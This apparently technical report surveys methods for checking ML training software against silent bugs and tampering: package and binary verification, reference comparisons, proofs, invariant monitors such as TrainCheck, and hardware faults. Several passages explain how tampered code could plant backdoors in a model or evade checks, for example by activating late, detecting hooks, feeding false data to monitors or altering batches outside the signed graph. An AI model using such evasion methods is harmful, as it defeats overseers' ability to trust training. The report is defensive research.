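*CHASE* (2026) cites a May 2025 report by the security company Socket about PyPI packages that used this kind of overwriting, through transitive dependencies, to steal users' private keys for the cryptocurrency Solana.

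Gao and colleagues expect few false alarms, but they don't measure how often packages modify each other for legitimate reasons. Such changes may be fairly common in AI training. Unsloth, the fine-tuning library whose developers traced the gradient-accumulation fault, speeds up training by replacing parts of Transformers with its own versions. Other packages replace functions to record measurements, support a new type of chip or work around a bug. A scanner would flag all of these, and it can't tell whether the new function computes the right result. To limit the work, an engineer could review each replacement once, record the hash of the file that makes it, and review it again only when that file changes.

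### Comparing a package with its source

In 2024, an attacker placed a backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools and a library that many Linux systems include. The attacker had contributed to the project for about two years and had become one of its maintainers. The backdoor gave its owner access to affected computers through OpenSSH, a remote login program that loads the XZ library on some systems.

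The attacker split the backdoor between the public source repository and the release archives that Linux distributions download. The repository contained the harmful machine code, disguised as damaged compressed files for testing. The script that extracted this code and built it into the library was only in the archives, so anyone who read the repository saw odd test files but nothing that used them.

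Comparing the release archives with the repository would have revealed the altered script. But release archives often contain generated files that are not in the repository, and the script looked like one of them. For the comparison to be useful, reviewers have to regenerate those files from the source and investigate any that differ.

A developer, Andres Freund, discovered the attack when he investigated why remote logins had become about half a second slower. A similar slowdown in a training step would be much harder to notice.

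Comparing a published package with its source repository works well if the package is written entirely in Python, because PyPI distributes that code in readable form. The comparison can't reveal harmful code that is also in the repository, and compiled files need a different check.

### Rebuilding compiled files

Much of PyTorch is compiled C++ and GPU code. To check that a compiled file matches its source, a team can compile the source again and compare the hashes of the two binaries. This requires a reproducible build, in which the same source always compiles to an identical binary. If the hashes match, either the binary came from that source or the same tampering affected both builds.

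Small differences in the build can make binaries differ even without tampering. Compilers may record the time or the name of the folder they ran in, and different compiler versions can produce different instructions. Some build scripts adapt the code to the processor they run on. A GPU library usually contains machine code for several generations of chips, so both builds need the same list of chips and the same version of NVIDIA's compiler. By default, that compiler can also write the name of a temporary file into its output, and the name may change between runs. NVIDIA provides an option that keeps it constant.

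Reproducible Builds' *pytorch*, a page of automated test results, lists PyTorch 2.6.0 as reproducible on 15 March 2025. The test built the package of the Linux distribution Debian twice for ordinary 64-bit processors. The result does not cover Debian's separate package for NVIDIA GPUs. It also does not show that the files on PyPI match their source, because PyTorch's developers build those separately, with different settings.

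Reproducible builds came up at least ten times in 11 of the 50 machine-learning projects surveyed by Gao and colleagues. A team that can't reproduce a published binary can still compile the library on its own machine and train with that build. The team then no longer has to trust the publisher's build machine, but it still has to trust its own compiler.

### A compromised compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained the danger of trusting a compiler in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). Compiler developers usually compile a new version of their compiler with an older one. Thompson showed how an attacker could exploit this:

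1. Change the compiler's source so that it adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the program that checks login passwords.
2. Make a second change so that, whenever the compiler compiles its own source, it adds both changes to the result.
3. Compile the altered source, install the resulting compiler and restore the original source.

From then on, the source code is clean, but the installed compiler adds the changes again whenever someone recompiles it, so reading the source of the compiler or the login program doesn't reveal them. Reproducible builds don't help if everyone uses the same compromised compiler, because they all get the same tampered binary.

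David A. Wheeler described a way to detect this attack in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005). It requires a second, independent compiler:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler. This produces a new compiler, X.
2. Compile the same source again, this time with X. This produces another compiler, Y.
3. Compare Y with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

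X and the suspect compiler contain different machine instructions because different compilers produced them. But if both do what the source specifies, they turn any program into the same binary. Y should therefore be identical to the suspect compiler, provided the suspect compiler was also built by compiling its source with itself. If the suspect compiler contains Thompson's changes, Y will lack them and the two binaries will differ.

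The second compiler can be slow or even contain a backdoor, as long as the backdoor doesn't affect this comparison. An attacker would therefore have to compromise both compilers in a coordinated way. The method needs a compiler that always produces the same output from the same input. Wheeler later applied the method to GCC, which PyTorch can use to compile code for ordinary processors. A successful comparison shows that the compiler matches its source, but somebody still has to check the source for harmful code.

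### Software without public source

Wheeler's method doesn't work for a compiler whose source is secret. NVIDIA does not publish the source of the program that turns GPU code into machine instructions for its chips. Other compilers, such as Clang and Triton, can do the earlier steps but rely on that program for the last one.

NVIDIA also distributes cuBLAS and cuDNN, its libraries for matrix products and other common neural network operations, as binaries. PyTorch calls them for much of its arithmetic on NVIDIA GPUs, so even a team that compiles PyTorch itself runs many kernels it cannot read or rebuild. NVIDIA has published part of its driver, but not the part that training programs call directly. AMD publishes the source of many of its equivalent libraries.

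Binaries can be examined without the source, but not reliably. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* tested whether AI models with analysis tools could find backdoors in binaries of about 40 MB. The best models, from early 2026, found 49% of them, but one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also reported backdoors in 17% of the clean files. A version of GPT-5.2-Codex found 46% with no false alarms. The test used web servers and similar programs for ordinary processors. NVIDIA's libraries are much larger, and the instructions that its GPUs run are largely undocumented.

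Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models*, made the task easier by comparing each new binary with the previous version. A language model summarised each changed function, rated its sensitivity, and then judged the update from the highest-rated functions. The best configuration found 64% of the updates with malware, and 98% of its alarms were correct.

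That second figure is high partly because three quarters of the test updates contained malware. The false alarm rate works out to about 4% of clean updates. If only one update in 1,000 contained malware, there would be about 60 false alarms for every correct one.

The rating is also better at detecting malware than altered arithmetic. It is zero unless a function threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability, and Udeshi and colleagues' examples of such threats include reading passwords, overwriting files and disabling services. A kernel that returns a slightly wrong matrix product does none of these things, so it would probably get a low rating. A team is more likely to find such a change by comparing the kernel's results with correct ones.

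## Testing the library against a trusted reference

To test a library's arithmetic, a team needs correct results for comparison. It can get correct gradients from the definition of a gradient, but for most other computations it needs a reference implementation. A differential test runs the library and the reference on the same input and compares the results. This works only if the reference doesn't contain the same fault, which is hard to ensure when most AI developers build on the same few libraries.

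### Checking gradients numerically

A team can estimate a gradient without the library's backward pass, by computing the loss slightly above and slightly below the current weight θ:

gradient ≈ (L(θ + h) − L(θ − h)) / 2h

For example, take L = θ³ at θ = 2, where the true gradient is 3θ² = 12. With h = 0.01:

(2.01³ − 1.99³) / 0.02 = (8.120601 − 7.880599) / 0.02 = 12.0001

If the library returns 11.4, it is off by 5%, far more than the estimate's own error of 0.0001.

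If h is too small, rounding distorts the result. With h = 0.000001, the same calculation in 32-bit numbers gives about 11.44. The format can't represent 2.000001 exactly, so the program shifts the weight by 0.00000095 but divides by 0.000001. A correct library would then seem wrong, and the faulty one would seem nearly right. Careful tests therefore use 64-bit numbers. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) describes a collection of quick tests for PyTorch models that includes such a check. The collection detected a missing factor in a hand-written backward pass, an error that four other testing methods missed.

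Checking one weight takes two forward passes, so checking every weight of a 7-billion-parameter model would take 14 billion. Developers instead test single functions on small inputs, or shift all the weights at once in a random direction and compare the change in the loss with the change calculated from the library's gradients. The random shift takes only two passes, but an error in the gradients of a few weights barely affects the result.

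A gradient check compares the backward pass with the forward pass, so it can't detect a loss function that computes the wrong value. The gradient-accumulation fault would have passed, because PyTorch correctly differentiated a wrongly defined loss. A hidden backdoor task added to the loss with a fixed weight would pass for the same reason.

### Comparing many GPUs with one

Training on one GPU is simpler than training on many, because the program doesn't have to split anything or synchronise the pieces. TTrace, the tool that Jiang and colleagues built, uses a single-GPU program as the reference for a distributed one:

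1. It runs the reference on a batch, then runs it again after changing the inputs randomly by about as much as rounding would. The difference between the two runs shows how strongly the model amplifies rounding at each point.
2. It gives the reference and the distributed program the same starting weights and the same data.
3. It runs one training step in each program. It records what goes into and comes out of every module (a layer or part of a layer), as well as the gradients and the updated weights.
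4. It joins the pieces from different GPUs into complete tensors (arrays of numbers) and pairs each one with its counterpart in the reference. The user has to state along which dimension the program splits each tensor. If two GPUs hold different values for numbers that should be identical, TTrace reports a fault at this point.
5. It computes the relative error of each pair and flags those above a threshold.
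6. To locate the fault, it runs both programs again and overwrites the inputs of every module with identical numbers. An error can then no longer spread from one module to the next, so a module whose results still differ contains a fault.

The relative error is ‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖, where A is the reference tensor and B is the tensor being tested. The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If A is (3, 4) and B is (3, 4.1), the norm of A is 5 and the norm of the difference is 0.1, so the relative error is 2%.

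In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, rounding changes a number by up to 0.4%. Suppose the second run of the reference changes layer 1's output by 0.3% and layer 20's by 0.8%, and the team sets each threshold at four times the measured change.

| Tensor | Change in the second reference run | Threshold | Error of the distributed program | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of layer 1 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 2.0% | Fault |
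| Output of layer 20 | 0.8% | 3.2% | 2.0% | Rounding |
| Gradient in layer 20 | 0.9% | 3.6% | 40% | Fault |

An error of 2.0% counts as a fault in layer 1 but not in layer 20, where more rounding has built up. In the two real bugs whose errors Jiang and colleagues plotted, the faulty values were off by about 100 times the rounding error of the number format, while errors in correct distributed programs stayed close to that rounding error.

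Condensing a whole tensor into one number can hide a small, concentrated fault. If all entries are of similar size and one in 10,000 is twice what it should be, the relative error is only 1%.

Jiang and colleagues collected 11 known silent bugs from the public bug reports of Megatron-LM and Transformer Engine, an NVIDIA library that Megatron-LM uses. TTrace detected all of them, including one that stopped the optimizer from updating the weights. They then tried many combinations of ways to split a model in the latest releases and found three new bugs, all of which produced wrong gradients. NVIDIA confirmed all three. TTrace detected the wrong embeddings in 54 seconds, while the loss curves took more than six hours to separate.

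TTrace detected 11 out of 11 silent bugs, but somebody had already noticed these bugs, so it may still miss others. The reference also has to fit on one GPU, so the team tests a reduced version of a large model and can miss faults that arise only at full size. Running the reference in the computer's main memory would help, but it would be slow.

### References from outside the tested code

Comparing the library with a single-GPU run can't reveal an error in how the library defines the model, because both programs use the same definition. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that uses references from outside the library. It compares tokens with those from the model developer's official tokenizer, loaded weights with the published files, and the optimizer's updates with a separate high-precision calculation. Its reference for the forward and backward passes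 is the model's published code, run on a CPU with 32-bit numbers.

Wen and colleagues applied it to five new models in three training frameworks and found 61 problems, of which 32 were silent. Comparisons of individual parts with a reference found 29 of the 32 first. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that also passed a trial training, in which the loss fell normally. Four examples show how varied they were:

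- In one framework's training of GLM-5.3-Flash, the loss ignored the token that ends a reply, so the model did not learn to stop.
- When a framework split the matrices of DeepSeek-V4-Flash across eight GPUs, certain weights received eight times their correct gradient, because the program added up the GPUs' results twice.
- A loader swapped the rows and columns of matrices in all 32 experts (parallel sub-networks) of gpt-oss-20b. The matrices were square, so their shape looked right.
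- An optimizer kept the weights in a 16-bit format, and 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed did not. Each update was smaller than the gap to the next number that the format could represent.

The gpt-oss-20b run started with a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48. Guessing uniformly among 200,000 tokens gives a loss of about 12.2, so anyone who knew what to expect could have spotted this fault from the first value. The trial training passed because it only tested whether the loss fell steadily.

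Plumbline measures noise in two ways, as the difference between repeated runs and as the difference between 16-bit and 32-bit results. It reports a fault if the relative error exceeds four times the larger of the two. The error reached 3.44 times the noise in correct runs and 4.35 times for the mildest known defect that failed the test, so a slightly weaker defect would have passed. The gap between correct and faulty runs is much narrower here than for the two bugs that Jiang and colleagues plotted.

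When a comparison's tolerance might hide a fault, Plumbline deliberately adds that fault to a copy of the data and accepts the test only if it detects the fault. A team worried about tampering could do the same with a hidden loss term.

### Proving that two programs are equivalent

Differential tests cover only the inputs that the team tried. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) points out that they provide empirical evidence, not a formal proof. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that proves that a distributed training plan gives the same results as the single-device model for every possible input.

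Suppose a layer computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and each of two GPUs calculates one of the products. The GPUs then have to add their results. If the program leaves out this addition, the first GPU continues with w₁x₁ alone. A numerical test in which x₂ is 0 would miss the mistake. TrainVerify would find it, because it treats the weights and inputs as symbols and checks whether w₁x₁ equals w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for all values.

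Writing out such expressions for a complete model would be impossible, so TrainVerify simplifies the task in two ways. First, it cuts the computation into stages, proves each one separately, and links the proofs using a record that matches the pieces on each GPU to their original tensors. Second, it shrinks the tensors. A matrix with 16,384 columns, split evenly among eight GPUs, follows the same pattern as one with 16 columns. Lu and colleagues prove that a result for the small version extends to larger versions with the same structure.

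With these methods, TrainVerify verified plans for Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters and DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. Verification took up to half a day for the largest models and minutes to hours for smaller ones. The proof doesn't require running the training at full scale, so it can cover models far too large for a single-GPU reference.

The faults TrainVerify targets are common. Lu and colleagues, who built it into the nnScaler framework, found 25 to 28 bugs specific to distributed training in the records of each of Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed and nnScaler. Developers and users took months to pinpoint one bug in Megatron-LM that scaled the loss incorrectly.

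The proof assumes exact arithmetic with real numbers, so it needs no tolerance, and even a tiny change to the plan would break the equality. But this also means the proof cannot detect faults that come from rounding, such as the lost updates in the 16-bit optimizer. The proof also assumes that the single-device description is right and that the software carries out the plan faithfully. It doesn't cover kernels, compilers or the programs that send data between GPUs, so a tamperer could alter a matrix-product kernel without changing the plan or invalidating the proof.

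### Searching for bugs without a second program

Library developers also use fuzzing, which means running software on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. A crash is easy to recognise, but a silent fault requires a rule for what the right result would have been. TransFuzz, the tool with which Zhang and colleagues found 31 silent bugs in PyTorch, derives such rules from old bug reports:

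1. A language model extracts from a report which function was faulty, under what circumstances, and how the fault became visible.
2. TransFuzz searches for functions that serve a similar purpose, even if their names differ.
3. The language model writes a test for each of these functions, including a rule for the correct result.
4. TransFuzz runs the test, and the language model judges whether the result is a real bug.

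One old report described functions that unexpectedly changed settings for the whole program, such as whether PyTorch records operations for the backward pass. TransFuzz used that report to test another function that manages such settings. Comparing a CPU with a GPU wouldn't reveal this kind of fault, because the behaviour is the same on both.

TransFuzz found 79 new bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow and Huawei's MindSpore, and 12 of them received entries in the public register of security flaws. Of the 79, 48 were crashes, including every bug it found outside PyTorch, so the evidence that it finds silent faults comes only from PyTorch. It also tests functions one at a time, so it would be unlikely to trigger code that activates only during a long run on many GPUs.

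A model developer who doesn't have time for fuzzing can at least test a few properties that almost every correct model has. torchtest2 runs up to 18 such checks on one batch of data, with a median run time of one second. In one check, it replaces the first example in the batch with a copy of the second and checks that the outputs for all the other examples stay the same. It also checks that every trainable weight receives a gradient, that frozen weights don't change and that each input affects the output.

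Gwardys tested torchtest2 by inserting typical mistakes into 191 models that had not been used to develop it. It detected 78% of 2,561 cases, while a program that monitored 100 training steps for warning signs detected 48%. torchtest2 also raised alarms on 11 of the unaltered models. Some of these alarms were false, but others identified real faults, such as three models in Transformers whose outputs did not depend on the mask used to exclude padding.

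In GCViT, an image model in the library timm, the output for one picture depended on which other pictures were in the batch. The code arranged shared data in the order 1, 2, 1, 2, but the next step required 1, 1, 2, 2. Loss curves and accuracy would not have shown this.

The detection rate is much lower for mistakes that people actually made. Gwardys examined 28 reproduced bugs from a programming forum. Nine were silent, and only three of those were of a type that torchtest2 could detect. The same was true of only three of the 18 silent training errors in another collection. Most of the rest were in data loading, the training loop or the software for distributed training, which a test of the model alone does not cover.

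### Tampering that starts late

All the quick tests above examine the start of training or a short trial. Altered code that activates only at the ten-thousandth step will pass them. A team should therefore repeat the comparison from checkpoints (saved states of a run) taken late in training.

The test has to restore the complete state, including the optimizer's data, the learning-rate schedule and the step counter. If it loads only the weights, the counter restarts at zero and the altered code remains inactive. Restoring the complete state can also go wrong by accident. Wen and colleagues found five silent faults in resumed runs. Repeats of the same run without a restart agreed on the loss to within 0.02%, but one of these faults moved it by as much as 3.7%.

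The team also has to measure rounding errors again at the late checkpoint, because trained weights may amplify them more than fresh ones do, and thresholds from the first step might then cause false alarms. Jiang and colleagues prove that layers are unlikely to amplify small errors much, but only for freshly initialised transformers, the usual design of language models. Their limit for gradients grows with each layer that the error passes back through. An error amplified by 1% per layer would grow 2.7-fold over 100 layers, but at 10% per layer it would grow almost 14,000-fold.

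Late checkpoints don't defeat every delay:

- **Altered code that keeps its own count.** It might count the steps since the program started instead of reading the official counter. Loading a checkpoint would reset that count, so the team would have to compare steps from the real run.
- **Altered code that acts at random.** If it acts on 1% of steps, the team needs to compare about 300 steps to have a 95% chance of including one.
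- **Altered code that requires many GPUs.** The distributed program has to run on as many GPUs as the real training, even if the test model is small.
- **Altered code that looks for tests.** TTrace records values through hooks, functions that PyTorch calls whenever a module runs. Other code in the same program can see whether hooks are present.

A team can test a training step without hooks by saving checkpoints before and after it and comparing them with a reference calculation of the same step. The team should compare the changes in the weights rather than the weights themselves. If a step changes the weights by 0.01%, an update in exactly the opposite direction leaves them only 0.02% away from the correct values, which is within any reasonable tolerance.

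### How independent the reference must be

Comparing two programs cannot reveal a fault that affects both equally. Suppose a compromised dependency makes PyTorch return 11.4 instead of 12 for a gradient. The single-GPU reference and the distributed program both import the dependency, both get 11.4, and the relative error is zero. A reference that Plumbline runs on an ordinary processor is safer, because it uses none of the GPU kernels under test. But published model code of this kind normally runs on PyTorch, so a dependency that overwrites a PyTorch function in both installations could still distort both results.

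The choice of reference depends on the type of fault. To detect tampering, the reference can be a clean copy of the same library. A team could compile it from reviewed source on a separate machine, or keep a version from before the suspected change, and install as few other packages as possible. An accidental fault would also be in the clean copy, so detecting it requires a reference that somebody else wrote.

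Tran and Dang (2026), in *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, compared PyTorch with numbat, a separate framework written from scratch in the programming language Zig. They used each one to fine-tune a 0.6-billion-parameter model on 168,574 medical questions and answers. Before training, both frameworks computed the same loss to six decimal places. Over 42 later measurements, the losses differed by 0.134% on average.

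Comparing the two programs exposed 17 faults that testing either alone had missed. The most harmful was a difference in how they formatted the medical text before splitting it into tokens, which changed the loss by 0.15, about 500 times as much as the arithmetic faults did. At least four of the 17 appeared only when other programming languages controlled numbat, so not all of them are PyTorch bugs. Tran and Dang reconstructed the list from their development records, so it doesn't show how many faults such a comparison usually finds.

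Tran and Dang point out that counting how many implementations agree can be misleading. They ran numbat from six programming languages, but all six used the same kernels, so their agreement is hardly evidence that the arithmetic is right. Even separate authors can make the same mistakes. Tran and Dang cite an older experiment in which independently written versions of a program failed on the same inputs more often than chance would explain.

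Agreement between two loss curves can also hide a small, steady difference. Tran and Dang treat the difference between their curves as unbiased because it changed sign 12 times in 41 intervals. However, independent random differences would change sign about 20 times, and numbat's loss was on average 0.078% lower. This pattern is probably harmless, since a gap between two runs tends to persist from one measurement to the next. But a tamperer could exploit a steady difference, because over 10,000 steps, errors that all point the same way add up to 10,000 times the size of one error, while random errors typically add up to about 100 times. Comparing the average direction of the gradient errors over many batches would reveal more than re-examining the losses.

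| Reference | What it still shares with the tested program | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The same installation on one GPU | Python packages, model code, kernels, compiler, driver | A reduced model |
| A clean copy of the library on another machine | Accidental faults in the source; NVIDIA's binaries, if it uses the same GPUs | Building and maintaining a second installation |
| Official model code on an ordinary processor | Often Python and PyTorch | Slow runs; not every model has such code |
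| An independent framework | Possibly the driver and the chip; mistakes that both groups of developers made | Implementing the model and the data processing twice |

A reference built on another well-known framework may not be fully independent of the library being tested. Google's JAX has its own compiler and model code, but on NVIDIA GPUs it calls cuBLAS and cuDNN, as PyTorch does, so a fault in either library could affect both frameworks. Running the reference on a CPU or another company's chip avoids this shared dependency.

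Most of the effort in using an independent reference goes into writing it and keeping it up to date. Architectures change often, and Wen and colleagues had to leave the layers of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash untested because Transformers did not yet support the model. Training the largest models twice in full is also infeasible. Even for their small model, Tran and Dang estimate that running all the trainings one after another on their two GPUs would have taken about 80 hours. A one-step test takes much less work and computation, because it needs only the first few layers with their real weights, a handful of texts and a simple program that can be slow.

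A compromised package could also overwrite the comparison itself, so both programs should write their tensors to files for a clean machine to compare.

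## Checking the training run while it runs

BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, trained on 384 GPUs for three and a half months. During that run, in 2022, copies of some of its weights drifted apart while the loss looked normal, and the developers took ten days to notice. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs what went wrong.

The GPUs held eight copies of the model, with 48 GPUs sharing each copy, according to figures from BigScience, the research project behind BLOOM. Within a copy, groups of GPUs split each layer's large matrices among themselves. Every GPU in a group kept all the weights of the LayerNorm layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the model, because these layers contain less than 1% of the model's weights.

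Before each update, the optimizer clips the gradients, scaling them down if their overall size exceeds a limit. When a gradient has copies on several GPUs, the optimizer should count it once in the overall size but scale every copy. DeepSpeed's optimizer skipped the duplicates when scaling, so only the first GPU in each group clipped its LayerNorm gradients. If the overall size was four times the limit, the first GPU scaled these gradients to a quarter of their size, while the others left them unchanged.

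Training continued with the mismatched copies, and the loss kept falling. The fault would have become obvious only when someone merged the copies into one file, either to use the finished model or to continue training on a different arrangement of GPUs. In a small reproduction by Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, merging the copies raised the test loss by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000. The BLOOM developers found the problem by luck, while investigating another error. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues report in their conference slides that diagnosis and repair took four more days, while in their paper they report nine days for merging the weights and limiting the damage.

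A simple invariant would have caught the fault:

*After every step, all GPUs that hold a copy of the same unsplit weight must have identical values for it.*

This check needs no reference implementation or tolerance. The copies start out equal and should receive the same update, so rounding should not make them differ. A difference of 0.00000001 in a single value is enough to report a fault.

### Learning invariants from correct runs

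A team could write such rules by hand, but libraries change quickly and many rules apply only in certain circumstances. TrainCheck, the tool that Jiang, Zhou and colleagues built, derives them from runs that it assumes to be correct, such as the official examples for a library:

1. It wraps the library's functions so that each call leaves a record of its arguments and results. It also records changes to the model and the optimizer, along with the step number and each GPU's role. To save space, it stores a hash of each tensor instead of the values.
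2. It searches the records for relations that fit one of five templates and treats each match as a hypothesis.
3. It tests every hypothesis on all the records and separates the cases where it holds from those where it fails.
4. It looks for a precondition, a set of conditions that is true whenever the relation holds and false whenever it fails. It discards hypotheses for which it finds none.
5. During a new run, it records only what the chosen invariants require and reports any violation while training continues.

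| Template | Example of an invariant |
|---|---|
| Two values are equal | Copies of an unsplit weight on different GPUs |
| One event contains another | The optimizer's step changes the weights |
| Functions run in a fixed order | The program clears old gradients before it computes new ones |
| An argument is always the same, or always different | Each data-loading process gets its own random seed |
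| A result has certain properties | The output has the number format that the settings require |

The precondition is what makes the BLOOM invariant usable. Suppose TrainCheck has three records from the same step:

| Record | Weight | GPU | Split between GPUs | In GPU memory | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | LayerNorm weight | 0 | No | Yes | 411977 |
| B | LayerNorm weight | 1 | No | Yes | 411977 |
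| C | Bias of a split layer | 1 | Yes | Yes | 650462 |

Records A and B have the same hash, and C's hash differs from theirs. A and B also have the same name, come from different GPUs and belong to an unsplit weight, so TrainCheck uses these conditions as the precondition. It drops the condition that the weight is in GPU memory, because that is true of all three records and doesn't separate the cases.

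In the example run, 38 pairs of weights differed for every pair that matched. TrainCheck still keeps this invariant because the precondition cleanly separates the matching pairs from the differing ones. A method that kept only relations that usually hold would have discarded it.

The example runs can be small. Two GPUs were enough to derive the BLOOM invariant, and none of the invariants in the paper's tests needed more than four GPUs and 100 steps. In a reproduction of the BLOOM fault, the optimizer first clipped gradients in the second step, and TrainCheck reported the mismatch in the third.

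However, the example runs must be free of the fault. If a team records them on an installation that already contains a compromised package, TrainCheck may learn the altered behaviour as normal.

### What TrainCheck detected and missed

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues studied 88 silent errors with known causes, most of them taken from GitHub bug reports. The developers' own code and the training frameworks each accounted for 32% of the errors, mathematical operations and hardware for 12% each, and compilers for 8%. Because the researchers chose well-documented cases, these shares are only a rough guide to how common each cause is. Still, they show that a team that checks only its downloaded packages would miss many faults.

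The main test used 20 reproduced errors, six from the study and 14 others. TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one training step after the fault took effect. It identified the exact cause in ten cases and came close in the other eight. Monitors of loss, accuracy and gradient size detected only two errors, and in both the model had stopped learning altogether. A tool that checks tensor shapes detected one.

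One of the 18 faults affected Pixtral, a model that processes images and text. The code that prepared its inputs returned only the first example of each batch, so the model never received the rest. TrainCheck had learned from a different model's training program that this step should not change the batch size.

The two errors that it missed were outside the data it records:

- **A wrong step count.** Transformers miscalculated the total number of steps when users accumulated gradients, so training ended too early. TrainCheck doesn't track ordinary Python numbers, because doing so would slow the program down too much.
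- **An incomplete checkpoint.** A faulty function failed to save some weights correctly. The error stayed inside that function's local variables and did not affect the training steps.

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues also applied TrainCheck to unexplained bug reports and traced six to previously unknown faults, five in DeepSpeed and one in Accelerate, a Hugging Face library for running training on several GPUs. Users had already noticed these problems. Three of the faults also made the program hang or raise an error, so they were not strictly silent.

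On 63 training programs without known bugs, TrainCheck's false-alarm rate was below 2% when it had learned from five or six similar programs and below 5% with two or three. Using invariants on a different class of program generally did not raise the rate, because many of them no longer applied. The exception was the class of small convolutional networks, where the rate rose from 0.65% to 2.62%. A single faulty run can still produce many irrelevant reports. In the Accelerate case, TrainCheck had learned from one quite different model and reported 100 violations, of which 48 were irrelevant. Half of those were reported because the program never called a function that its model doesn't use. An engineer can dismiss such reports in groups but still has to read them.

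According to the paper, checking 100 invariants slowed training by less than 2% for most realistic programs. The slides give a limit of 11%. Very small models ran up to 1.6 times slower, because the recording took up a larger share of each step. Six example programs can produce about 3,000 invariants, so a team has to choose which to check. The measurements come from machines with at most eight GPUs, so they are weak evidence of the slowdown on a run of BLOOM's size.

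Detection also depends on whether the examples TrainCheck learns from use the faulty feature. Only one of 15 available DeepSpeed tutorials trained a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. If TrainCheck learned from a random selection of these tutorials, it could easily miss a fault in that feature.

TrainCheck's bigger limitation for detecting tampering is that it monitors only Python code, so it can't examine what happens inside a kernel. Its wrappers also interfere with torch.compile. The copies of the weights would still match if an altered matrix product gave every GPU the same wrong result, or if every GPU ran a loss function with the same hidden task.

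### Comparing the computational graph

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed a more specific check against altered loss code, based on PyTorch's computational graph. An expert builds the graph for the correct training program, inspects it and signs it. The developers publish the signed graph with the model's code. During training, a monitor checks that the graph attached to each new loss value exactly matches the signed one.

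The monitor has to do this at every step, because an attacker can plant a backdoor by altering only some steps. Counting calls to the loss function instead wouldn't be enough, because the attacker's code can calculate the second loss with basic operations, without calling that function.

The proposal assumes that the attacker can change only the code that computes the loss, not the optimizer or settings such as the learning rate, and that the attacker can't alter the trusted graph. A compromised Python package violates the first assumption because it can overwrite the optimizer as easily as the loss function. It could then change the weights directly without altering the graph.

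There seems to be a gap even if both assumptions hold. In many libraries, the loss code receives the batch and runs the model on it. Tampered code could replace a few examples with copies that contain the trigger and the attacker's labels, then compute a single loss as usual. PyTorch records only operations that gradients have to pass through, so changes made to the input beforehand would not appear in the graph. Comparing a hash of the batch that enters the model with a hash from the data loader would help close this gap.

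Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built a prototype that lets users display and compare graphs, using Graphviz, a program for drawing diagrams. A version for current frameworks would have to allow for legitimate differences between graphs. A mixture-of-experts model may use different sub-networks from one step to the next, torch.compile merges operations, and a new library version may build the same layer differently. The training team would need a signed graph for each permitted variant, and each additional variant gives an attacker more ways to avoid detection.

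### Where the checker runs

TrainCheck attaches its wrappers by replacing functions in the running program, which is also how a compromised package can alter a library. Gao and colleagues warn that such a package could also overwrite the checks and any stored hashes they rely on. Checks inside the process are therefore suitable for detecting accidental faults, but passing them is only weak evidence that the library has not been tampered with.

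A checker that runs as a separate process on the same machine is harder to overwrite, especially if it runs under another user account. However, it needs special permissions to read the training program's memory, and the weights are in GPU memory, which is even harder to inspect from outside. It is simpler for the training program to send data to the checker, but a tampered program could send false data. To pass the BLOOM check, it would only have to report the same hash for every copy.

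Running the checker on a separate machine protects it if an attacker gains full control of the training machine, but the training machine can still send it false data. The checker should therefore use files that the training run needs, especially the checkpoints. The finished model comes from the last checkpoint, so code that hid its changes from that file would also remove them from the model. Falsified intermediate checkpoints are harder to rule out, because someone has to recompute the training steps between them.

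The amount of data determines how often this is practical. A full BLOOM checkpoint takes up 2.3 TB, so copying one at 10 GB per second would take almost four minutes, far too long to do after every step. The LayerNorm weights are much smaller. BLOOM has 70 layers with two LayerNorms per layer, and each LayerNorm contains 28,672 values, for a total of about 4 million values, or 8 MB in a 16-bit format. A separate machine could easily compare all the copies of these weights whenever the run saves a checkpoint, which would have exposed the BLOOM fault without adding any code to the training process.

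A sensible compromise is to run quick invariant checks inside the training process at every step and to examine checkpoints on a separate machine. The outside check detects faults later, but a compromised training package can't overwrite it.

### Faulty GPUs that look like software bugs

A violated invariant may be caused by faulty hardware rather than software. GPUs sometimes return wrong numbers without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Meta for training on 16,000 GPUs. Hardware failed about every 2.78 hours, and 1.4% of the failures were silent corruption by a GPU, or about one case every eight days.

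Zheng and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance. Memory error correction, temperature readings and status reports showed nothing unusual. Some GPUs failed only with certain kernels, number formats or ranges of values, which explains why standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective devices. Testing only new hardware would also miss defects, because about 40% of them appeared around a year after installation.

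One such defect made a simple remainder calculation return a wrong token number. The program crashed later in correct code, so the error message pointed engineers to the wrong place. In another case, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint. At least six had sudden jumps in the loss at different steps, while others ran normally. A deterministic software fault would have recurred at the same step.

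ByteDance now diagnoses such cases with a system called SDCHunter. It requires deterministic training, in which the same checkpoint, data and software always produce identical bits on healthy hardware. The engineers fix the random seeds, the choice of kernels and the order in which GPUs combine their results. They keep these settings on during normal training, so that they can repeat any suspicious step exactly. When something looks wrong:

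1. SDCHunter reloads a recent checkpoint and divides the copies of the model into two halves. Both halves process the same data.
2. It compares hashes of the tensors that pass from one group of layers to the next. This adds less than 4% to the running time and takes fewer than 100 steps.
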